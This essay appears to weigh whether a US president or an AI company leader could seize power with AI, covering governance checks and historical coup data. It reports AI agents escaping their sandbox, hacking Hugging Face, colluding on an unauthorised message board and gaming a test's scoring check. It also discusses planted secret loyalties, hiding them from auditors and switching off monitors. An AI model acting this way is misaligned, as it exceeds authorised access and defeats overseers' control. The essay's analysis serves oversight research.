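Researchers have met the first two conditions on a small scale. In an experiment described in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger gave some models narrow loyalties, and auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell them from ordinary ones. Nobody yet knows whether current methods can produce broad loyalties. In another experiment, reported in Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors uncovered a planted goal, but only when they had the model's weights and training data. Few outside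 auditors get either. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that because each loyalty has a specific beneficiary, defenders have the advantage of knowing what kind of bias to look for.

The closest case in a product people use came in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Users noticed the behavior quickly, so it is a poor example of a secret loyalty.

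Once AI systems design their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without further orders. But it could also fade, change or be discovered in each generation. If it has a 95% chance of remaining intact and undetected each time, its chance of doing so through ten generations is only about 60%.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes several advantages for defenders. The leader has to tell an AI what he wants, and his instructions leave a record. Only about 25 people are high-priority suspects, so auditors can test for loyalty to each of them by name. Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check each other's work. But a record is useless if the chief executive decides who may read it, and rival models can't check a company's models well if that company pulls far ahead, which the essay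 describes as more likely than not.

Finally, the state has to depend on the compromised systems. It already uses a few companies' models widely. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier AI serves millions of military personnel on classified networks and supports targeting. Congressional offices and executive agencies use many of the same models, so a small bias in one model could influence many decisions.

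Biased advice could help a coup, though it isn't the same as force. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already won. This might work much as capturing the radio station did in past coups. It would fail if the officers used several advisers or called each other.

Davidson and colleagues also describe two ways for a company leader to gain military force without selling the army a compromised weapon. He could use superior AI to hack the army's robots, but that works only if the army has many robots and enough of them share the same weaknesses. Or he could build an industrial empire of factories and general-purpose robots and switch it to making weapons when the government tries to break up his company. That would require the company to invent years' worth of technology in months and the government to let it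 build the factories.

### Acting openly or in secret

Davidson told Filan that a company leader and a president would each find one part of taking power easier. A company leader has exclusive access to the AI by default because his company makes it. A president would have to intervene heavily in its development to get the same access, for example by taking over a company or creating a national project.

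The president can more easily put loyal AI into the government and the army, because he can do it openly and claim that the law entitles him to its obedience. A company leader has no such claim, so he has to hide the AI's loyalty from customers, auditors and most of his own staff, which is much harder technically. He may not know until late in the process whether it can stay hidden. Davidson suspects that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, an honest assessment would be that the plotter might get caught.

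Armies are also complicated. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to run different equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone directly. A company leader would need his AI to help design enough of these systems that all of them ultimately answered to him. Contractors' engineers might spot flaws in the designs. The military also worries about Chinese spies inside AI companies, so it has reason to look for tampering, whoever is behind it. Davidson thinks controlling such a sprawling system may be impossible, which he counts as a reason for hope.

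Acting openly also lets opponents respond early. When the government tried to punish Anthropic, everyone knew at once, and the company was in court ten days later. Opponents can't organise against a secret plot until they discover it, and by then it may be too late. So a president faces less technical risk than a company leader but more political resistance.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that presidents could use AI with secret loyalties too. Every body now able to test government AI, such as the National Security Agency, belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for a hidden loyalty to a company or to China, but much less reason to look for one to the president. AI companies also depend on the executive for contracts, chip export licences and antitrust decisions, so they may try to please it without being asked.

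There is no evidence that a company has secretly made its AI loyal to a president. A president who wanted this would need help from people inside the company, and any of them could expose him. But if a president and a company leader worked together, they would have legal authority and exclusive access to the AI, and nobody in the executive branch would have much reason to look for the plot. Safeguards that rely on governments and companies watching each other wouldn't help much if their leaders were working together.

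### Could a plotter trust his own AI?

Filan offered a reason for hope, which he called "hopium". An AI that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive can presumably also hide a goal of its own. A chief executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI should therefore worry that it is only pretending to be loyal to him and will end up ruling in his place.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because the chief executive might have good evidence that the AI had no wish to deceive him, even though he would know it was able to deceive people. An AI that passes outsiders' tests because the company taught it how may be unable to cheat its way through the company's own, better tests. Davidson also expects planted loyalties to become possible before AI can scheme this well by itself, because a large team with plenty of time can work out how to hide something much more easily than a single AI system can on the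 spot.

Filan replied that even a 5% chance of handing the world to a disloyal AI should deter people whose lives are already very comfortable. Davidson answered that a company willing to release its AI has already accepted that risk, so only the extra risk from the coup should count.

Suppose a founder values absolute power at 100, his present life at 90 and a takeover by disloyal AI at −1,000, on the scale used earlier for leaders' motives. Suppose also that his coup is certain to succeed if the AI is loyal. With a 5% chance that the AI is disloyal, the coup is worth 45 to him, half as much as his present life. But if he is going to release the same AI anyway, staying within the law carries the same 5% risk and is worth only 35.5, so the coup looks better.

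Filan then pointed out that a plotter would want to push his AI into the army and the government faster than he otherwise would. Davidson hadn't thought of this and agreed it was a good point. In the example, if the faster rollout raises the risk of a takeover from 5% to 6%, the coup is worth only 34, and the founder is again better off obeying the law. But Filan accepted that a plotter may not need to spread his AI much further if companies are already putting theirs everywhere. The added risk would deter only people who take the danger of disloyal AI seriously.

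A president faces the same danger. If he wrongly believes his robot army is loyal, his coup may succeed, and the machines may then remove him. Company leaders probably know more about how unreliable their AI is, so this danger may deter them more than it deters presidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of how well a leading company controls its AI. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in isolated environments that were meant to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

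Two researchers from METR, an institute that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a days-long hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

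The agents were trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that this effort was pointless because the company's scoring system didn't make the check the agents were trying to get around.

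This supports Filan's doubts about whether a plotter could rely on his AI. No human had directed the attack, and the agents picked up goals from each other. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". A leader with thousands of such agents couldn't be sure whose orders they would follow, and a rival might be able to secretly add a few of his own. A plotter would also have to worry about agents resisting him, since some agents refused to take part in the attack and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

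The agents were also bad at keeping the break-in secret. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible. A coup plot that spread into another company's systems would probably end in arrests.

But cheating on a test is very different from pretending to be loyal while waiting to take power. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI had poor control over its agents, but weak evidence that AI has secret ambitions. OpenAI also hadn't used its normal protections. It later found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. Its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Davidson could reasonably say that a careful company can make its AI much more reliable than these agents were.

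A plotter would find it harder to be careful, because many of these protections work by alerting people, and he wants as few people as possible to see what his AI is doing. He could switch off the alerts and risk losing control, as OpenAI did, or he could have AI systems do the monitoring and hope they are loyal. This conflict between secrecy and control makes Filan's objection stronger than it seemed in the interview.

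However, the incident also suggests that a plot might go unnoticed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. If unauthorised activity on this scale can go on for weeks in a company that isn't trying to hide it, a chief executive who was deliberately concealing a plot might get much further.

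OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and isolation of powerful models. But researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The episode makes a company plot look easier to start unnoticed but harder to carry out as planned.

### What exists in late 2026

Neither route is open yet, but parts of both already exist.

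| What a plotter would need | Route | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread AI in government and the military | Both | Exists, mostly as an assistant to people |
| Contracts that allow any lawful use | Executive | Exist, including one with OpenAI |
| Machines that can replace most soldiers and police | Both | Don't exist, though the Pentagon wants to spend far more on autonomous weapons |
| AI that can run a frontier company's research alone | Mainly company | Doesn't exist, though AI does a growing share of the work |
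| One company far ahead of its rivals | Mainly company | Doesn't exist, since the leaders are often only months apart |
| Narrow secret loyalties | Company | Exist in experiments |
| Broad secret loyalties that survive serious audits | Company | Nobody has shown that they are possible |
| Reliable control over thousands of agents | Both | OpenAI didn't have it in July |

An elected leader in office would need fewer new things than a company leader to seize power with AI. The elected leader mainly lacks machines that can operate without people. The company leader lacks those machines too, and also needs automated research, a big lead over rivals, and AI with a kind of secret loyalty that nobody has demonstrated.

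*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that AI will automate AI research before it can control robots well enough to provide force. If so, a company leader could build secretly loyal AI systems years before there is a robot army for them to take over. Davidson and colleagues warn that even a very thorough military inspection could then come too late, because the AI systems that helped design the weapons would already be loyal to someone else.

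## What can restrain or remove each

Either route to power would probably take months or years, so others would have time to intervene if they had the means. Formally, a US president and a company leader answer to similar bodies.

| Check | On a US president | On a company leader |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Citizens, every four years | Shareholders, usually once a year, unless a founder holds most of the votes |
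| Dismissal | A majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate, over weeks or months | A majority of the board, in a day, unless a founder controls the board |
| Courts | Anyone his orders harm, with emergency rulings in days or weeks and final ones in years | Prosecutors, regulators and injured parties, usually over years |
| Time limit | Automatic, after two elected terms | None |
| Refusal | Officials and soldiers, at once | Employees, at once |
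| Exposure | Journalists, inspectors and whistleblowers, at any time | Journalists and whistleblowers, at any time |

### Will voters punish a leader who breaks the rules?

An election removes a would-be autocrat only if enough of his own supporters desert him. Nearly all Americans tell pollsters that they value democracy, but they give up nothing by saying so. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) measured what people would give up for democracy.

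Researchers asked a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed at random in party, policies and personal background. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party. Because these positions were assigned at random, the researchers could work out how many votes a candidate lost by holding one.

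On average it lost a candidate 11.7% of the vote. In match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and held views typical of those parties, the loss fell to 3.5%. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views punished candidates least, and supporters of both parties were more forgiving of their own side.

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 race for a Montana seat in Congress. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters in politically moderate areas turned against him, but those in strongly partisan areas barely reacted, and he won.

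If 3.5% of voters switch sides, a candidate who would have won 52–48 loses, but one who would have won 54–46 still wins. Elections therefore deter undemocratic conduct mainly where they are close. Svolik later helped run similar experiments in seven European countries, where supporters of the illiberal right were the most forgiving of such conduct.

Voters might react more strongly to a real president closing Congress than to a hypothetical candidate closing polling stations. But a president who dismantles democracy step by step never has to ask them to accept anything so drastic. AI could help by tailoring the president's excuses to each voter, though it couldn't hide a cancelled election.

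### Who can outvote a founder?

Shareholders can normally replace a company's directors, who can then replace its chief executive. The four leading American AI developers considered here have each limited this power in a different way.

Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public's Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, Musk held about 94% of the Class B shares and roughly 85% of all votes, so in practice he cannot be removed from either position without his consent.

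This is unusual even among companies with dual-class shares. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that boards of such companies typically keep the formal power to remove a chief executive. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, urged SpaceX to drop the extra votes, which had no time limit under the plan, or at least end them within seven years. Musk had told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

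Mark Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta also carry ten votes each, which gives him about 61% of the votes with less than a sixth of the shares. Meta's board could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed changes and lost. Legal claims have cost Meta more than shareholder votes have: according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who raised the issue.

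OpenAI has no controlling founder. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission against profit. A non-profit foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove its directors, who choose the chief executive. But Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many people sit on both boards, many of whom joined after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in 2023. The foundation's directors would often be judging their own decisions, so Whitehead concludes that power lies increasingly with Altman. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but that doesn't help much against a leader who keeps his best model inside the company.

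### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between its founders and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace those four directors with others who will dismiss him.

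Seven founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Unlike Musk, Amodei could therefore lose a vote to his colleagues. But the seven have worked closely together for years, and one of them is his sister Daniela, the company's president. She also sits on the committee that helps choose directors, which Nasdaq's rules allow because the trust controls most of the board (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

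The trust can be overruled too, by the founders and employees acting together, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote on such matters through another class of shares, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the trust can restrain a founder acting alone but is only a weak check on founders whose employees support them.

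Selling shares to the public did little to make these leaders easier to remove, because neither SpaceX nor Anthropic, which listed in November, gave new investors enough votes to replace them. The offerings did force both companies to publish their control arrangements, and listed companies must keep reporting their finances. Financial reporting makes it riskier to hide spending on a plot, but it won't reveal a secret loyalty.

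### Impeachment

Congress needs far more agreement to remove a president than a board needs to dismiss a chief executive. The House of Representatives can impeach, or charge, a president by a simple majority, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can keep a president in office. The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the Senate has convicted none of them.

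A week after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the House impeached Donald Trump for inciting it. The Senate did not vote until more than three weeks after he left office, and the 57–43 majority for conviction was ten votes short of the two-thirds required. The threat of impeachment can still force out a president whose own party abandons him, as Richard Nixon's did before he resigned in 1974.

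A faster procedure lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president within hours by declaring him unable to do his job. But he chose them all, and if he objects, they need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to keep him out.

AI doesn't change these thresholds, but it could shorten the time available. If machines that obey the president can secure the capital in a day, a procedure that takes a month will come too late unless Congress starts it beforehand. But few politicians will vote to remove a president of their own party for something he hasn't yet done.

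### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, and no investor could overrule them. But they gave Microsoft, the largest investor, almost no warning and didn't explain the decision fully to the staff or the public.

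By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned and brought him back. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him three days earlier. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

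One reading is that the employees were a check on a reckless board. They had built the company's technology and knew Altman better than most outsiders did. The directors gave them no good reason for a decision that could have destroyed their work, and a board that can't justify a dismissal to anyone may itself be abusing its power.

On the other reading, the employees defeated the only body that could legally restrain Altman. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his departure put the deal in doubt. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said staff believed the company would collapse unless he returned, and that some feared retaliation if he did. Employees also signed the letter by name, so anyone who refused risked standing out.

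We can't tell from the signatures how many people trusted Altman and how many were protecting their shares or following their colleagues. Either way, the board's legal power had little effect once nearly everyone refused to work for his replacement. Directors who want to remove a popular chief executive need a credible successor and evidence they can show the staff immediately. The employees might have acted differently if the board had produced proof of a planned coup.

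AI could strengthen or weaken a board's power to remove a chief executive. If AI did most of the company's research, the directors could dismiss him without fearing that the staff would leave. But if the AI kept following his instructions after his dismissal, he would still control it despite losing his title. A company that automates its research therefore needs a reliable way to transfer control of its AI to whomever the board appoints.

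### Courts and presidential immunity

A court can block a president's order without removing him, sometimes quickly. In the Anthropic dispute, a judge suspended Trump's order within a month. But the federal marshals who enforce court rulings work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president, so a ruling restrains him only if he or his subordinates choose to obey it.

Presidents now have less to fear from criminal law than they used to. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a president has absolute immunity when he uses his core powers, which include granting pardons and discussing investigations and prosecutions with Justice Department officials. For his other official acts, prosecutors must show that the charge wouldn't intrude on the work of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

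Courts also may not examine a president's motives when deciding which of his acts are official. This matters for a self-coup because many of the steps, such as moving troops and dismissing officials, can look like routine government. Presidents lawfully do both all the time, and often only the purpose of an order shows that it is part of a plot.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who organised a military coup to stay in power would now be immune. Chief Justice John Roberts accused the dissenters of fear-mongering with extreme hypotheticals, but he didn't explain how his rule would apply to a coup. A future court could still decide that an attempt to overturn an election is unofficial and so not immune, but a president planning one has a much better legal argument than before.

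The ruling doesn't protect the people who carry out the president's orders. An officer who fires on Congress can go to prison, so he has a good reason to refuse. The president can offer him a pardon, but only for federal crimes. If a machine carries out the order, nobody but the president has to fear prison, and he may be immune. The ruling would therefore be more dangerous if AI could carry out such orders than it is today.

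A company leader has no such immunity, and police can arrest him at home. His main protection is that investigators may not know there is anything to investigate. He could also try to befriend a president, who can pardon him and has authority over federal prosecutors, but state prosecutors could still prosecute him.

Shareholders can sometimes sue as well. Someone with nine Tesla shares won a ruling that cancelled Musk's pay package, though an appeal later restored it. At SpaceX, investors need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. The Tech Portal put the company's value at about $1.77 trillion at the offering price, so a 3% stake was worth roughly $53 billion. SpaceX also bars shareholders from suing as a group or having a jury trial.

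Few shareholders will sue to prevent a coup, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over private documents. The OpenAI founders' worries about dictatorship became public this way. SpaceX's rules make such disclosures less likely.

### Term limits

The 22nd Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. A president's term ends automatically at noon on 20 January, whereas impeachment requires Congress to act. From that moment, soldiers and officials owe obedience to the next president.

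Soldiers tend to back whoever they expect their comrades to back, so the date also helps them act together. Everyone has known it for years, so each soldier knows when the others will change sides, and even a president with far better AI than his opponents can't hide that the date has passed.

Some lawyers argue that the 22nd Amendment forbids only being elected a third time, so a two-term president could return by becoming vice-president and then succeeding the president. The 12th Amendment makes this doubtful, because it bars anyone ineligible to be president from becoming vice-president. Repealing the limit would require two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states.

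Term limits have weaknesses, though. A president in his last term no longer has to worry about re-election, and the deadline may tempt him to seize power before it arrives. Four years is also plenty of time to fill an army with obedient machines if AI progresses quickly.

Frontier AI companies have nothing comparable to a term limit for their chief executives. At Anthropic, the founders' special share disappears once most of them have left, but they don't have to leave by any set date. Investors wanted a seven-year limit at SpaceX, which would have been closer to a term limit. Musk could still have stayed, but he would eventually have needed other people's votes.

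### Officials and employees who refuse

In January 2021 Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official who supported his false claims of election fraud, acting attorney general. The department's other leaders told him they would resign together if he did, and that evening he dropped the idea.

This resembles what happened at OpenAI. In both cases, people with no formal power over the decision reversed it within days by threatening to leave together. But the officials were restraining a leader, while OpenAI's employees wanted theirs back. Mass refusal serves whatever goal the staff have, so it protects the public only if they care more about the law than about their leader.

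Most federal officials have some legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, although the Trump administration has moved to weaken it for an estimated 50,000. A company, by contrast, can usually dismiss an AI researcher at will, but he risks little by refusing an order while rivals still want to hire him.

AI weakens the threat of staff resignations more directly than it weakens any other check on either leader, because a leader whose AI can do the work can accept the resignations and may even welcome them. This check could weaken sooner in AI companies than in government, because computers can already do much of a researcher's job but can't yet do a police officer's.

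### Whistleblowers and the press

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The complaint became public the following month, and the House impeached Trump in December. One official with a legal channel for complaints was enough to start the process, though the Senate later acquitted Trump. Congress created inspectors general to investigate such complaints inside government agencies, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night.

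Outsiders have more difficulty learning what happens inside a company than inside a government. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. The company dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. California now protects employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said neither company was acting responsibly. Current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Discussing his case in the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees speaking out, because citizens can vote out a government but have hardly any influence over decisions inside a company. They are right that this dependence is fragile, and it becomes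 more fragile as fewer people know what a company's best systems are doing.

Leaders can also use AI to find a leaker, by having it read every message and file-access record in an organisation. Musk has a further advantage because SpaceX owns both xAI and the social network X, so he controls one of the main places where people would discuss any wrongdoing exposed at his AI company.

### Outside checks on AI companies

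Governments and independent evaluators could inspect AI companies without waiting for an employee to come forward, but so far most of their access depends on the companies' consent.

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company leader planning something illegal would lose nothing by signing it. Illinois requires audits of AI companies by law, which makes the audits harder to abandon. But an audit protects against a coup only if auditors can examine the models a company uses internally and check them for hidden loyalties.

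Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could be read to include a company's own use of its systems. Regulators there might therefore be able to demand information about an unreleased model, though a company would probably challenge the demand in court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to an FTC official cited by Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which makes it more powerful than any voluntary auditor. But Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so it may be reluctant to act against a company whose leader he likes. He could also use its inquiries to pressure a company he wanted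 to control.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could be the most useful of these measures, because evaluators who are there every day can notice things a visiting auditor would miss. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as confirming the promise but leaving any slowdown in AI development to the industry as a whole.

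To be useful, outside evaluators need to see internal models as well as finished ones, and they need to be able to report to someone outside the company without its permission. If the chief executive can end their access whenever he likes, he can do it just before he starts to plot. But ending it would be a warning, as long as the public knew that the evaluators had been there and had left.

### When the leader has much better AI

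Checks that depend on discovering a secret weaken most when the person being checked has much better AI. Auditors are less likely to find a hidden loyalty, and directors may know the company only from reports that the chief executive's AI wrote. Journalists and evaluators can still uncover a secret by luck, but not reliably.

Having many such bodies helps only if they don't all depend on the same thing. Suppose five of them each have an independent 40% chance of discovering a plot. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. But if all five use the same AI model to read the company's records, and the plotter controls that model, they may all miss the plot. The bodies should therefore use models from different companies and employ some people who can examine the evidence themselves.

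Checks that depend on public facts hold up much better. People don't need powerful AI to know that a president has cancelled an election, ignored a court or stayed beyond his term. The difficulty is making him leave, which may become impossible once he has enough machines that obey only him.

A company leader's plot is harder to detect than an elected leader's, but easier to stop. However good his AI is, the police can arrest him and engineers can cut the power to his data centres, as long as someone discovers the plot before his AI has spread to computers they can't reach or gained control of weapons.

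The safest time to limit either leader is before he has much better AI than the people checking him. Congress could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, and a company could require several people to approve any change to what its most powerful models are trained to do. Either leader would then have to get rid of the safeguard before he could outwit the people checking him, and others would have a chance to see him do it.

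## What past seizures of power show

Elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their own power many times in the past hundred years. No company leader has taken over a rich modern state, although companies have conquered large territories and helped overthrow weaker governments. This history suggests that elected leaders are the greater danger, but nearly everyone who has seized a state needed people to fight for them.

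### Counting takeovers

Researchers disagree about what counts as a seizure of power. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) note that when a leader expands his power, scholars of democracy call it "executive aggrandizement" or an "autogolpe", while scholars of autocracy call it "personalization" or "power-grabbing". Their own term, "incumbent takeover", covers both a president who closes parliament and a dictator who sidelines his own party, so a count of such takeovers doesn't directly give a rate for elected leaders.

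Coup registers differ too. Unlike the Cline Center's register, the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) doesn't count self-coups as coups. Some researchers have built their own lists, as Zhu did for 1945 to 2023 in *Coups and Autocoups*.

Even a single register can change a lot. The Cline Center listed 981 events in early 2023 and 1,161 three years later. According to its version history, at least 113 of the additions came from checking other researchers' work rather than from new coups, and another team had considered and discarded 66 of these. The Cline Center also reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil, presumably the plot to keep Jair Bolsonaro in office after he lost the election, from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. Each such decision slightly changes the calculated success rate of coup attempts.

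Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, measures how democratic a country is instead of counting coups. It combines data from more than 4,200 experts into scores from 0 to 1. A country counts as "autocratizing" if its electoral democracy score falls by more than 0.01 in a year and by more than 0.1 in total over several years.

By this rule, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found 44 autocratizing countries in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. The number of liberal democracies, which have effective courts and legislatures as well as fair elections, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025.

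But V-Dem measures democratic decline regardless of who causes it. Its list of declining countries includes Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers took over, and Peru, where some observers blame the legislature. A rate for elected leaders has to come from data that separate them from soldiers. V-Dem's scores also depend on judgement, and experts who read the same alarming news may all mark a country down.

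### From sudden coups to gradual takeovers

Elected leaders seize power suddenly less often than they used to. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) counts five executive coups in the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Military coups against democracies had also become much rarer than in the 1960s.

Executive aggrandizement became more common instead. The leader makes each change through laws and referendums, so he can claim that voters gave him a mandate for it. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* cites scholars on how frequent this has become, including Milan Svolik, who ran the candidate experiments with Graham.

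In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won a large majority in 2002 and passed hundreds of laws. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved constitutional changes that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the constitutional court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister much more control over the body that oversees judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. After a failed military coup in 2016, Erdoğan cracked down on the opposition, universities and the press. Within two years, he had turned a ceremonial presidency into a very powerful one.

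Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, measured the shift with data on 5,563 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1920 and 2019. After 2000, a democracy's annual risk of a military coup fell by 0.9 percentage points, while its risk of an executive takeover rose by 0.6. The overall risk fell slightly, but elected leaders accounted for a larger share of it.

Sudden attempts still happen. Tunisia's president, Kais Saïed, carried out a self-coup in 2021. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the order down within hours. Yoon later lost his post. South Korea is rich and had been a democracy for more than 35 years, so neither wealth nor experience of democracy guarantees that a leader won't try.

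### How often do elected leaders take over?

Brownlee and Miao's counts allow a rough estimate of the rate. They found 28 democratic breakdowns between 2000 and 2019, and their description of the cases implies that at least 18 were executive takeovers. By the Freedom House figures they quote, the world had 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end. If there were about 115 throughout the 20 years, that makes 2,300 country-years. A democracy usually has one chief executive at a time, so these are also roughly 2,300 leader-years:

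18 / 2,300 ≈ 0.8% per leader-year

At this rate, an elected leader who stays in office for eight years has about a 6% chance of seizing power. With only 18 cases, chance alone means the true annual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.2%.

Rich democracies are much safer. The table shows Brownlee and Miao's estimates of how likely a typical democracy is to survive for 20 years at different incomes, not counting income from oil and similar resources. The last column converts each estimate into an annual risk.

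| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Annual risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Slightly over one in three | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

The 0.15% annual risk for rich democracies includes military coups, so the risk from elected leaders alone should be no higher. At that rate, eight years in office carry a risk of about 1.2%. Earlier researchers had found that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. Brownlee and Miao found two exceptions between 2000 and 2019, Turkey and the Maldives.

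Hungary could be a third case, which would raise the count by half. Brownlee and Miao expected its political system to restrain Viktor Orbán and didn't count it as a breakdown. But Nord and colleagues classify Hungary from 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections aren't free and fair enough to count as democratic. I think Nord and colleagues are closer to the truth, since Orbán had weakened the courts, the press and the fairness of elections.

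### Choosing a comparison for the United States

The rate for rich democracies may be too low for a democracy already in decline. Nord and colleagues report that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years. Their measure of how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third in a year. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in overall democracy than the United States, five after military coups and Tunisia after a self-coup. US elections remained largely unaffected.

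Researchers disagree about how often democratic decline ends in breakdown. In V-Dem's data, 15 of the 28 declining democracies (54%) have already broken down. Brownlee and Miao found that democracy broke down in only eight of the 30 countries (27%) that backslid between 2000 and 2019.

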